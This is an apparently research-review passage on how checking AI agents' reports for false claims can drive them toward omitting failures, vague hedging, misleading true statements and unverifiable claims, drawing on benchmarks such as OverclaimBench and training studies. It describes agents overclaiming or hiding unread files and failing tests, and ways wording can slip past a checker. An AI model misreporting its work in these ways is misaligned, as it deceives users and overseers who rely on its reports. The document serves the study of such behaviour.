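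Truth tellers again gave more checkable details than liars, 7.2 against 3.8, but the gap of 0.5 standard deviations was less than half as large as before. Liars also gave fewer uncheckable details, not more as predicted, at 13.8 against 17.6, though that difference could be chance. The ratio of checkable to uncheckable details did not differ significantly either. The total number of details separated liars from truth tellers better than the number of checkable details did, as it had in the original data.

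Only 46% of the participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details, so the study may be a weak test of how people respond to checking. Other studies have found differences between truth tellers and liars ranging from none to very large. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso, Vrij, Nahari and colleagues, combined 20 results from 1,532 people and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. That is close to the Amsterdam figure and well below the original one.

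Liars thus seem to say less rather than add claims that nobody can check. The Italian politicians also said less after a fact-check. The only clear evidence of people choosing vague messages comes from the laboratory games, where the researchers offered those messages as options. When people choose their own words, the evidence that they leave things out is stronger than the evidence that they make more vague or uncheckable claims.

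### Which of these results apply to trained models

The findings about readers carry over to AI agents most easily, because people often grade models' answers, and people in these experiments gave too much credit to silence and vagueness. Deversi and colleagues told readers the true number after every round, and the readers became harder to fool over the 15 rounds. Someone who grades an agent's report may never find out that it left out three failed tests, and so may have no chance to learn. These experiments don't show how far language models used as graders share this weakness.

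The findings about writers need more care when applied to AI agents. Serra-Garcia and colleagues explain their result partly by a moderate aversion to lying, which makes a true but vague message more attractive than a false one. People with this aversion have some reason to avoid a false claim even when nobody could check it. The mismatch penalty discourages only the false claims that the checker can catch, so the training reward gives a model no reason to prefer a vague truth to an uncheckable falsehood. The experiments may therefore understate how readily training could produce reports like E, which claims careful review that nobody recorded. A model may also have habits of honesty from earlier training, which could work like an aversion to lying unless the new reward weakens them.

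Reputation is another difference between the politicians and an agent under the simple mismatch penalty. Pagella Politica seldom checks the same mid-ranking politician twice within a short time, so the politicians had little reason to expect another fact-check soon, yet they changed what they said for weeks. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely reason is that each further exposure does more harm than the last, because voters lose patience or because a reputation for false claims damages a career. The simple mismatch penalty doesn't grow with each offence, so it gives a caught agent no reason to be more careful than its chance of being caught again would justify.

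Politicians also know which of their sentences a fact-checker could test, and the leaders in the investment game could see every vague option on the screen. Training, by contrast, can only reinforce evasions that a model already happens to write. The shift may therefore appear later in a model than in a person, and a short training run in which reports stay specific is weak evidence that they will remain so.

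## Leaving failures out of the report

The politicians and liars in the previous section mostly responded to checking by saying less. An agent can do the same by leaving a failure out of its report, as in Report C, which mentions the edit to the retry code but not the three failing tests.

### Why the checker misses it

A claim checker compares only the report's claims with the records, so it doesn't check for failures the report leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the same problem in document summaries. A summary can leave out a decision or condition the reader needs even when the source supports every statement in it.

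One remedy is to give a language model the full record and ask it whether the report leaves out anything important. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes that software drafts from transcripts of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one known error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. They asked model judges, in eight designs, to score the notes against the transcripts.

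The judges scored 0.79–0.94 at separating flawed notes from clean ones when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. On single notes, no design reliably flagged omissions more often than it flagged perfect notes. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but did not make the flags more useful.

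Detection improved when the model listed the facts that the transcript establishes and then looked for each one in the note. A pipeline built this way caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean ones. A single prompt that covered both steps caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, so even this method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that review lists of acceptable answers. On lists whose correct contents the researchers could compute exactly, the reviewer beat chance by 0.28 at catching wrong entries but by only 0.04 at finding missing ones. The models suggested about 1.1 additions per complete list, but when two entries were missing, they recovered them only 10–15% of the time.

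Checking agents' reports is easier in one respect, because test logs and error codes mark many failures explicitly. A program could list every failure in the log and check whether the report mentions it. For Report C, that list would contain the three failing tests. But the log of a long task may contain dozens of failures that the agent later fixed, and a report that mentioned them all would be hard to read.

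### Which omissions mislead

A reasonable way to judge an omission is whether the missing fact would change what the reader believes about the finished work or does next. If the agent's first edit to the payment code contained a typo that stopped every test from running, and the agent fixed it a minute later, leaving that out is ordinary summarizing. But omitting the three tests that still fail is concealment, because a developer who knew about them would probably not accept the change.

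Graders may disagree about which facts pass that test. When Fox and colleagues asked two frontier models to rate the importance of the same medical details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, using a written rubric to rate a different set of details, reached 0.66. Fox and colleagues also point out that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the transcript, so a reward that penalized every missing fact would penalize good summaries.

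In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) call a report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as the user required, but the trajectory doesn't show that it did. They don't rate individual facts. If an agent can't open a required file and uses another source instead, its report is faithful if it discloses this and unfaithful otherwise. By this standard, Report C is probably unfaithful, because a user who asked for a bug fix will read "I updated the retry logic" as meaning that the bug is fixed.

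An agent may also have a good reason to withhold something, such as confidentiality. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which personal agents divide up work for their users. Two users have told colleagues in confidence that they will not work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of the two must. Another agent keeps asking for reasons.

An agent in this position can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, give in, or keep insisting without giving a reason. Taraz and colleagues count the last option as honest. They count presenting some other true consideration as the actual reason as deception, because listeners then come to believe something false. Among agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those made false claims or misled in this way.

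The same distinction applies to reports. An agent that writes "Three retry tests fail, and I can't share the customer records that trigger them" withholds a detail but discloses the failure. Report C gives the reader no sign that anything is missing. Confidentiality often justifies leaving out the cause of a failure, but rarely the failure itself.

### How often agents leave gaps unmentioned

The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues make up OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents hide a gap in their work. Each task asks the agent for a one-page brief based on many files, and the researchers planted defects in those files for it to find.

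| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Release decision for a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 |

The instructions asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files left out something the user had requested. The agents could also have read everything, since the largest set of files filled 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models.

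Those eight ran in their own companies' command-line tools. Four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

A program worked out which files each agent had opened. For incomplete reviews, a model judge then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files. Every run received one of four labels:

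| Label | Meaning | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | At least one line of every file reached the agent | 366 | – |
| Admission | The agent disclosed that its review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| Omission | It neither disclosed the gap nor claimed a full reading | 213 | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim | It falsely claimed to have read files in full | 409 | 52.8% |

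Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of all runs, and 80.4% of those reviews misled the reader by omission or overclaim.

Reports that left out failures were often carefully worded to stay accurate. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21. A checker would mark the first statement as supported and might well leave the second undetermined. In an honest report on the same proofs, Claude Opus 5 said how many it had read line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

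To test the judge's consistency, Smyth and colleagues had it label each incomplete review eight times. It gave the same label every time for 91.1% of them. In 43 of the 69 reviews with inconsistent labels, the labels varied between omission and overclaim. A mismatch penalty depends on that distinction, so an agent could gain by writing borderline sentences.

### Comparing models

The models differed greatly in how they misled the reader, but less in how often they did:

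| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 219 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Counting only false claims would make Claude Sonnet 5 look more than six times as bad as Grok-4.6, but the shares of their incomplete reviews that were misleading were much closer: 82.7% for Sonnet and 75.6% for Grok. If one model had moved from Sonnet's pattern to Grok's while being trained with a mismatch penalty, that would be a clear case of displacement.

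But this comparison can't show what caused the difference between the two models. Smyth and colleagues tested finished products and did not vary their training. The models also ran in different tools, each with its own instructions and way of managing context, and the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

The results suggest that the tool affects how often models omit the gap. The seven models that ran in Claude Code omitted it in 0–22.4% of their incomplete reviews, while the five that ran in other tools omitted it in 30.0–65.9%. Four of the seven came from companies other than Anthropic. To test the effect of training, an experiment would have to compare the same model, in the same tool, before and after a change in its reward.

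OpenAI had reported that it reduced false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that learning to admit defeat on an impossible task may not carry over to admitting to skipped files. It doesn't prove that the training failed, because these tasks were tedious rather than impossible, and nobody ran a version of GPT-5.6 without the training.

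### What the gaps cost the user

An unread file matters little if it contains nothing important, so Smyth and colleagues used the planted defects to check whether agents missed important problems when they skipped lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

Agents missed 32.4% of the defects in reviews where they had touched every file. Where they had not, they missed 42.0% if they did not mention the gap, 58.2% if they overclaimed and 76.8% if they admitted the gap. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were especially hard to spot, which may explain part of their high miss rate. An admission at least warned the user that defects might remain, whereas a user who gets no warning may take the report as a clean result.

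### Delegating the reading

An agent that reads everything has no gap to hide, so better coverage might solve the problem. Smyth and colleagues tested this by telling six Claude and GPT models either to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents or to do all the work themselves. They ran each model 100 times under each instruction.

| Outcome | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
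| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 runs | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit overclaims | 207 | 98 |
| Omissions | 69 | 85 |
| Admissions | 66 | 12 |

Delegation improved the reviews and halved the number of explicit overclaims. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But omissions rose slightly, even though far fewer reviews were incomplete, and admissions almost disappeared. As a result, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

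The three Claude models account for much of the change. When they worked alone, they never omitted a gap without also overclaiming, but with subagents they did so in 18 of their 85 incomplete reviews. The tasks were the same and the models received no training, so an instruction about how to organize the work was enough to change how they misreported it.

The main agent may leave out some failures because its subagents never told it about them. In that case, rewarding the main agent for honesty about what it knows would not fix the omissions unless the subagents also reported honestly.

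OverclaimBench supports only limited conclusions about everyday work. It has five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues made large and intricate partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Agents may also act differently if they suspect a test. The standard for having read a file is lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half the lines, and the researchers did not count claims of full reading in those runs as overclaims. The benchmark may therefore understate how often reports mislead.

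### Leaving out work the agent did

Agents also leave out changes they made successfully. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description for reviewers. They manually classified 432 requests in which the description did not fully match the code. In 45.4% the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Such omissions were the most common problem for Cursor (52.8%), OpenAI Codex (41.9%) and Devin (41.0%).

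Leaving a change out of the report can mislead a reviewer as badly as hiding a failure. If an agent fixes the retry bug and also changes a security setting, a reviewer who learns only about the bug fix may never look at the setting. A mismatch penalty gives the agent no reason to mention the setting.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. Gong and colleagues found a serious mismatch in only 1.7% of the pull requests, while Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports, but the two studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues used a rough automatic score based on the length of the description, the file types it mentions and the kind of task. The score missed almost half of the mismatched descriptions in a sample they labelled by hand, and it can also penalize short but accurate ones. Few other studies cover work that agents did but did not claim, and Xu and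 colleagues explicitly exclude it.

Yang and colleagues describe a case where penalizing false claims could produce this kind of omission. An agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places in a program, but in one of them it had only imported the tooltip code. A faithful correction would list the six places that got a tooltip and say that the other still needed work. Deleting the whole claim would also remove the falsehood, but the user wouldn't learn what the agent had done. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the report separately from the task and warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission.

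### Training a model to make only true claims

A training experiment shows how much true information such a reward can remove. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to answer questions more truthfully. Neither model worked as an agent or reported on its own actions.

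For long answers, a model judge split each answer into claims and checked them against a reference text. An answer earned 1 if the reference supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for poor formatting and thin content.

This reward scheme favours short answers because every claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 14 claims is entirely right 49% of the time and an answer with six claims 74% of the time.

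The table shows MiMo-7B's results before and after training, for the version in which the judge scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The last two columns are the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were true and the share that were false, respectively.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share of claims true | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
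| FACTS Grounding (from a supplied document) | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| FActScore (from memory) | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |
| LongFact (from memory) | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 |

On FActScore the model mostly dropped false claims, so its answers lost little. On FACTS Grounding, where most of its claims had been true, it dropped about six true claims per answer along with about two false ones. Judged only by the share of true claims, its answers improved on both tests. According to *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), early methods for scoring long answers focused on that share and neglected missing facts.

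The models also learned to refuse. In the evaluation, Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as correct. The share of MiMo-7B's FActScore answers counted as fully correct rose from 1.0% to 21.2%, and human evaluators found that the trained model refused about 20% of the questions. Refusals alone could therefore account for nearly all of the rise. Refusing was often sensible here, since four in five of the untrained model's claims on this test were false. The models also learned to refuse early in training. On short trivia questions, wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 training steps, while right answers increased only slightly until later.

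This is evidence that rewarding only truth makes a model say less, but not that it makes a model conceal failures. Wang and colleagues' model dropped statements it might have got wrong. An agent that leaves out three failing tests drops a statement it would certainly get right, so the omission helps it only if the grader gives more credit to reports without bad news. The reward was also harsher than a mismatch penalty, since one unsupported claim removed the whole reward even if nothing contradicted it. Deducting a fixed amount for each contradicted claim would push models less strongly towards short reports.

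### Three attempts to restore the detail

Wang and colleagues called the short answers an evasive strategy and tried three ways to prevent them.

The reward included a penalty for uninformative answers from the start. A judge rated how informative each answer was. A bare answer lost 0.2, one with some extra detail lost 0.1 and a rich one lost nothing. The models in the table trained with this penalty, and their answers still became much shorter. The penalty may have been too small. In the 95% example, a bare answer with six claims earns 0.74 − 0.2 = 0.54 on average, and a rich one with 14 claims earns 0.49. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.25 for the longer answer to earn more, and the model would then make more false claims.

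In another version, a judge compared each answer with one from the model before training, and the new answer earned a point only if the judge found it more informative. Answers stayed accurate but did not become meaningfully longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original answers contained so many false claims that the judge preferred the new, shorter ones, even though it was supposed to ignore accuracy.

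The last version directly rewarded the number of claims, as a fraction of the number in the original model's answer. Answers became longer late in training, but this version was the least accurate of the three on all three tests. False claims counted as much as true ones, so this reward conflicted with the reward for accuracy.

Another weakness of counting claims in agents' reports is that it ignores what the claims are about. An agent with this reward could correctly list every file it had edited and still leave out three failing tests. Later attempts to reward detail therefore also score its relevance, but a checker of agents' reports needs something narrower. It needs a list of the failures still present when the agent stopped, so that it can check whether the report leaves any out.

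## Vague and hedged wording

A list of remaining failures would expose Report C, which leaves out the tests. But an agent could pass a loose version of that check by writing "Some retry tests may need another look." This mentions the failing tests, but a developer could take it to mean that the tests are out of date.

### Six vague sentences about one test run

Each sentence below obscures the payment agent's result (37 passes and three failed retry tests) in a different way. The verdicts are predicted from the steps a checker follows, not measured.

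| Form | Sentence in the report | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic hedge | "The retry fix should now work." | Undetermined, or contradicted if the checker ignores "should" |
| Approximator | "Nearly all tests pass." | Supported |
| Disjunction | "The failures come from the new code or the test setup." | Supported |
| Unquantified improvement | "Retry handling is more robust." | Undetermined, or dropped |
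| Agentless phrasing | "The retry logic was reviewed." | Supported or undetermined |
| True but misleading | "37 tests pass." | Supported |

The verdict on the epistemic hedge depends on whether the checker keeps "should" when it splits the report into claims. If it drops the word, the claim becomes "the fix works", which the three failures contradict. If it keeps the word, the claim is about what the agent expects, which no log records. An agent that had not run the tests could honestly write the same sentence, but here it is strategic hedging because the log supports a definite statement.

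"Nearly all" is a fair description of 37 out of 40 tests, so a checker should accept it. But the other three cover the feature the agent had to fix, and the phrase would be just as accurate if they covered something unrelated.

An "or" statement is true if either half is true, so a checker needs evidence for only one. Suppose an agent reports that a test failed because of either the test setup or the new code. If the log shows the new code returning a wrong value, the checker accepts the whole sentence, even though it may lead the developer to blame the test setup.

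Calling something "more robust" gives no measure or baseline. A checker that extracts only factual claims may treat the phrase as opinion and drop it before looking at any evidence. Dropping vague claims also inflates verification coverage. If a report has six checkable claims and four vague ones, its coverage is 60% when the checker counts all ten and 100% when it drops the vague ones.

A passive claim such as "the file was reviewed" doesn't identify the reviewer, who could be the agent, a subagent or a colleague, so the checker doesn't know whose records to search. If the checker accepts any sign of a review, a single command that opened the file is enough to support the claim.

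The last sentence is exact and unhedged, but it misleads because the reader doesn't know there were 40 tests. To catch this, the checker would have to consider what a reader is likely to infer, since the claim is correct and would pass a stricter check.

### A penalty on hedges in image captioning

Hedging under a reward that counts errors has been measured in at least one task, image captioning, where a model writes a long description of a picture. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training method that deducts reward for errors in the caption. The researchers expected the model to lower its error count by writing "possibly" or "A or B", so they added a penalty for such hedges.

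The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that accepts images, to imitate captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro on two million images. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 images, with eight captions for each. Gemini also acted as the judge. Given the picture, the new caption and a reference caption it had written, it listed the differences between the two captions, checked each against the picture and recorded which caption was wrong. By default, a false claim counted as 1.6 errors, a missing detail as 1.25 and a flaw of style as 1.

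The main version of the reward is R = ½ − ½ × (E₁ − E₂)/(1.6 × D), where E₁ and E₂ are the error totals of the new caption and the reference, and D is the number of differences. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a fixed neutral reward, because otherwise a short or noncommittal caption could look perfect. The simple mismatch penalty doesn't have this safeguard.

Two measures target hedging. The judge's instructions treat "possibly red" as an error if the picture clearly shows red, but allow it if the picture is unclear. A program also counts hedging phrases from a fixed list, which covers expressions of uncertainty such as "might be", approximations such as "roughly", either-or descriptions of colours, objects or numbers, and admissions such as "hard to tell". The program allows one of these for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by exp(−0.1 × the number above the allowance).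 One extra phrase reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%.

Suppose the judge finds five differences and the reference caption has no errors. An error-free caption scores 0.5, and one that wrongly calls a red awning orange scores 0.4. If the model writes "red or orange" and the judge accepts it, the caption scores 0.5 without the hedging penalty, so hedging never scores worse than naming a colour. With the penalty, and with the allowance used up, the hedged caption scores 0.45. Naming a colour is then better if the model has more than about a 52% chance of being right.

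### What the hedge penalty changed

Hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the words in the model's captions when it was trained without this penalty, and 0.89% when it was trained with it. In a 250-word caption, that is about 4.4 hedges without the penalty and 2.2 with it. The allowance at that length is two, so the model trained with the penalty hedged about as much as it could without being penalized.

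Accuracy hardly changed. The model trained with the penalty made 1.52 false claims and left out 0.80 facts per caption. In another comparison, a model trained with the same error weights but without the penalty made 1.60 false claims and left out 0.76 facts. That model is probably the same unpenalized model.

The comparison shows that a penalty on certain phrases makes a model use them less. It doesn't show that the reward for accuracy had increased hedging, because the researchers give no hedge rate for the model before reinforcement learning. The model may have picked up its 1.75% hedge rate by imitating Gemini's captions. In both runs, the judge also counted unjustified hedges as errors, so neither reward punished only plain falsehoods. Hedging could have been more common under a reward that did.

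The hedge rate counts only phrases on the penalty's list, so a model that switched to other vague phrases would appear to have stopped hedging. The researchers name this as a remaining way to cheat the reward. The rate also does not separate justified hedges from evasive ones.

The false-claim counts cannot fill that gap. They come from a separate test on 160 images, in which Gemini compared each caption with one written by a person and then checked the differences against the picture. A claim counts as a hallucination (an invented detail) only if the picture contradicts it, not if the picture can't settle it or the judge is unsure. The researchers call the result a conservative estimate. A model could lower its count by replacing false claims with claims that the picture can't settle.

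### Fewer errors and fewer facts

For comparison, the researchers trained two other models with a holistic reward, a single score from 0 to 10 that a judge gave the whole caption. Only one of the two judges saw a reference caption. The researchers instructed both judges to penalize strategic hedging, and to penalize invented details more than missing ones.

False claims fell quickly under both rewards, but the number of missing facts rose and the captions became much shorter, especially without the reference. The models also became worse at describing how many objects a picture contains, with their F1 score on a public test falling from 44.1 before reinforcement learning to 37.0 with the reference and 31.1 without it. The main ClaimDiff reward raised the score to 49.8. Telling the judge to punish hedging did not stop the models from avoiding risk, since they could leave details out.

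The same exchange appears within the ClaimDiff reward when the researchers change its weights:

| Weights for style flaws, missing details and false claims | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first and last rows, the model made 0.86 fewer false claims per caption and left out 0.43 more facts, or about one fact lost for every two false claims removed. The counts of missing facts are less reliable than the counts of false claims. When GPT-5.2 repeated the judging, its counts per caption correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts.

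As with the medical notes, the judge detects more when it has facts to look for. When the researchers removed the human caption, Gemini found 0.97 false claims in the same model's captions instead of 1.52, and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80.

### Vague wording without any checker

Vague wording can also increase when training involves no checker. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded them for satisfying users. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

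The main setting is a simulated shop. A customer who can see only the prices of three products asks an assistant which of them has a certain feature. The assistant has a table of features with some entries missing. A model judge, o3-mini, checks the answers for four faults. *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. *Paltering* means misleading someone with literally true statements, as in "37 tests pass". An *unverified claim* is a confident assertion without evidence, and *empty rhetoric* is fluent language with no substance.

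All four became more common after training, in the shop and in two other sets of prompts. Liang and colleagues report these increases as percentages, without making clear whether they mean percentage points:

| Fault | Shop | Advice from 100 kinds of assistant | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
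| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |

In one example, a customer insisted on a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast. The table had no HDR information for any of the three sets. Before training, the assistant recommended one of them but said it wasn't certain the set had HDR. After training, it told the customer that two of the sets were "likely to have HDR capability".

Plain falsehoods increased along with vague qualifiers. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b, one of the two models tested, claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the entry was missing, it did so in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards, while the share of answers that left the question open fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

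A penalty for contradicting the same table could apply to false claims about products that lack the feature, but not to claims about products whose entry is missing.

Liang and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the separate effect of each of the four faults on the value of the product the customer chose. Paltering lowered the value by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, when it was the most harmful of the four. The effect of unverified claims barely changed (0.58 and 0.53). Weasel words lowered it by 0.15 before training and had no significant effect afterwards.

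If agents' reports followed the same pattern, a penalty that only turned false claims into misleading true ones could leave users no better off. Nobody has tested this, and the evidence comes from small models, released in 2023 and 2024, that gave advice about products rather than reporting on their own work.

### The dispute over the index

Liang and colleagues also measure indifference to truth with what they call the Bullshit Index. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about whether a product has a feature and take the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief, p. They then set y to 1 if the model tells the customer that the product has the feature, and to 0 if not. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y. It is close to 0 if the model claims a feature only when it believes the product has it, and close to 1 if the model makes the claim regardless of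 what it believes.

The index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). A low index does not prove that a model is honest, because one that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an r of −1 and an index of 0. The formula also allows a claim only two values, so it has no separate value for a hedged answer such as "may have HDR".

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit does not apply to language models because they aren't agents. It criticizes an earlier paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, but the objection also bears on the index, which requires a model to have something like beliefs. Liang and colleagues answer similar doubts by arguing that a model has beliefs in effect, because it represents some statements as more probable than others. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, avoids the question by applying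 the term to any process that rewards convincing statements regardless of their accuracy, even one without beliefs or intentions. None of these views changes the rates of false claims in the shop.

On the advice prompts, GPT-4o-mini's index was 0.952 and GPT-4o's was 0.987, so close to the maximum that the index could hardly rise further. The published correlations also do not fit the index's formula. GPT-4o-mini's correlation is −0.48, which should give an index of 0.52. Dividing each of the six published correlations by ten reproduces all six index values, so a misplaced decimal point is the likely cause. Liang and colleagues caution that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and that the index works better for simple assistants than for tasks such as coding.

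The counts of weasel words are also unreliable because people disagree about what is vague. When ten people judged each of 30 answers, their agreement on weasel words was 0.03, barely above chance. The model judge matched the majority on 83.3% of the answers, but most answers received the same label, which makes a high match rate easier to reach. In another study, people who read the judge's reasoning agreed with it 90% of the time, though seeing the reasoning probably influenced them.

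### Raters who prefer confidence

A checker that penalizes definite falsehoods pushes a model towards cautious wording, but human raters may push it the other way. DeVilling argues that people comparing two answers tend to prefer the fluent, complete one over the one that admits uncertainty, even when the uncertain answer is more accurate, so training on their choices teaches models to sound sure. His paper is a philosophical argument based on existing studies, not new data.

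He also shows why wording matters even when a model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. If it states every answer flatly, the reader has no way to know that 15 are wrong. Honest hedging would tell the reader to expect about that many errors.

The results from the shop fit his argument. After training, more than 80% of the answers received the highest satisfaction rating, although false claims had become much more common. But the results can't show whether the raters liked the confident tone or the good news that the product had the feature. The claim "All 40 tests pass" is also both confident and good news.

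Rewarding a model for each item its answer satisfies on a list of requirements can also push it to assert more. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a model rewarded this way began writing much longer answers and failed about 2% more often on requirements to avoid invented information. The researchers think it was writing more in order to satisfy more of the list.

Models may also decline openly, as Bottman and Oblomkov's did in school mathematics. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained separate models on mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The share of "I don't know" answers rose with the penalty and differed by 34 percentage points between the models. A vague answer to a mathematics problem earns nothing, so declining was the only safe choice. A report on a coding task leaves far more room for vague claims.

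Confidence and vagueness can also go together, because tone and content are separate:

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | "All 40 tests pass." | "Retry handling is significantly more robust." |
| **Tentative** | "I think three of the 40 tests fail." | "Retries might be somewhat better." |

A checker can contradict a confident, specific claim, and raters who dislike doubt would mark down tentative claims, whether specific or vague. A confident, vague claim avoids both penalties. An agent trained with such raters and a mismatch penalty might therefore use fewer hedges and more sweeping generalities. A list of phrases like the one in *ClaimDiff-RL* would miss this change, since "significantly more robust" contains none of them.

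No experiment has combined the two pressures, but one form of vague wording can replace another even without training. When Liang and colleagues told models to reason before answering, most of them used fewer weasel words, but paltering and empty rhetoric increased. In GPT-4o-mini, paltering rose by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%.

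## Claims about effort, intent and effects that leave no record

An agent could name all three failing tests, avoid hedging, and still claim, as in Report E, that it reviewed every edge case carefully and that customers will see fewer duplicate charges. Neither claim is especially vague, but the checker can't confirm or refute either.

### Why the record falls short

Claims like these escape the record for different reasons, so different evidence would settle them:

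| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental act | "I considered every edge case." | The model's reasoning, and a test of each case |
| Reason | "I skipped staging to keep the change simple." | Repeated runs without the stated reason |
| Action outside the logged environment | "I told the support team." | The messaging system's own records |
| Future or downstream effect | "Customers will see fewer duplicate charges." | Data on charges after the release |
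| General assurance from a narrow test | "Retries should work normally in production." | A test under production conditions |

The closest thing to a record of a mental act is the reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they answer or act. In its system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety, OpenAI reported that monitors that read the trace inferred a model's behaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, cites experiments in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect the process behind their answers. Traces may also become less useful. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is far harder to monitor, and the model can control what it writes there.

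A developer can ask the agent to list the edge cases and then test the code on each one. The tests don't prove what the agent considered, but they show whether the code works in those cases, which matters more to the user.

A developer can test an agent's stated reason by changing the task so that the reason no longer applies, then checking whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the agent skips the staging test in 18 of 20 runs and says each time that it wanted to keep the change simple. If it still skips the test in 18 of 20 runs when the test takes a single command, simplicity was probably not the reason. This shows the model's tendency across runs, but not why it skipped the test in any one run.

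Logs seldom show an agent's motive. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. A model then labelled the form and cause of each problem. Where the agent had misreported its own work, about 48% of the cause labels were "cannot determine". Even a complete log can fail to show the motive. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 includes a test for models that use a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A log would show that the calculator ran, but not that the model ran it to avoid citations.

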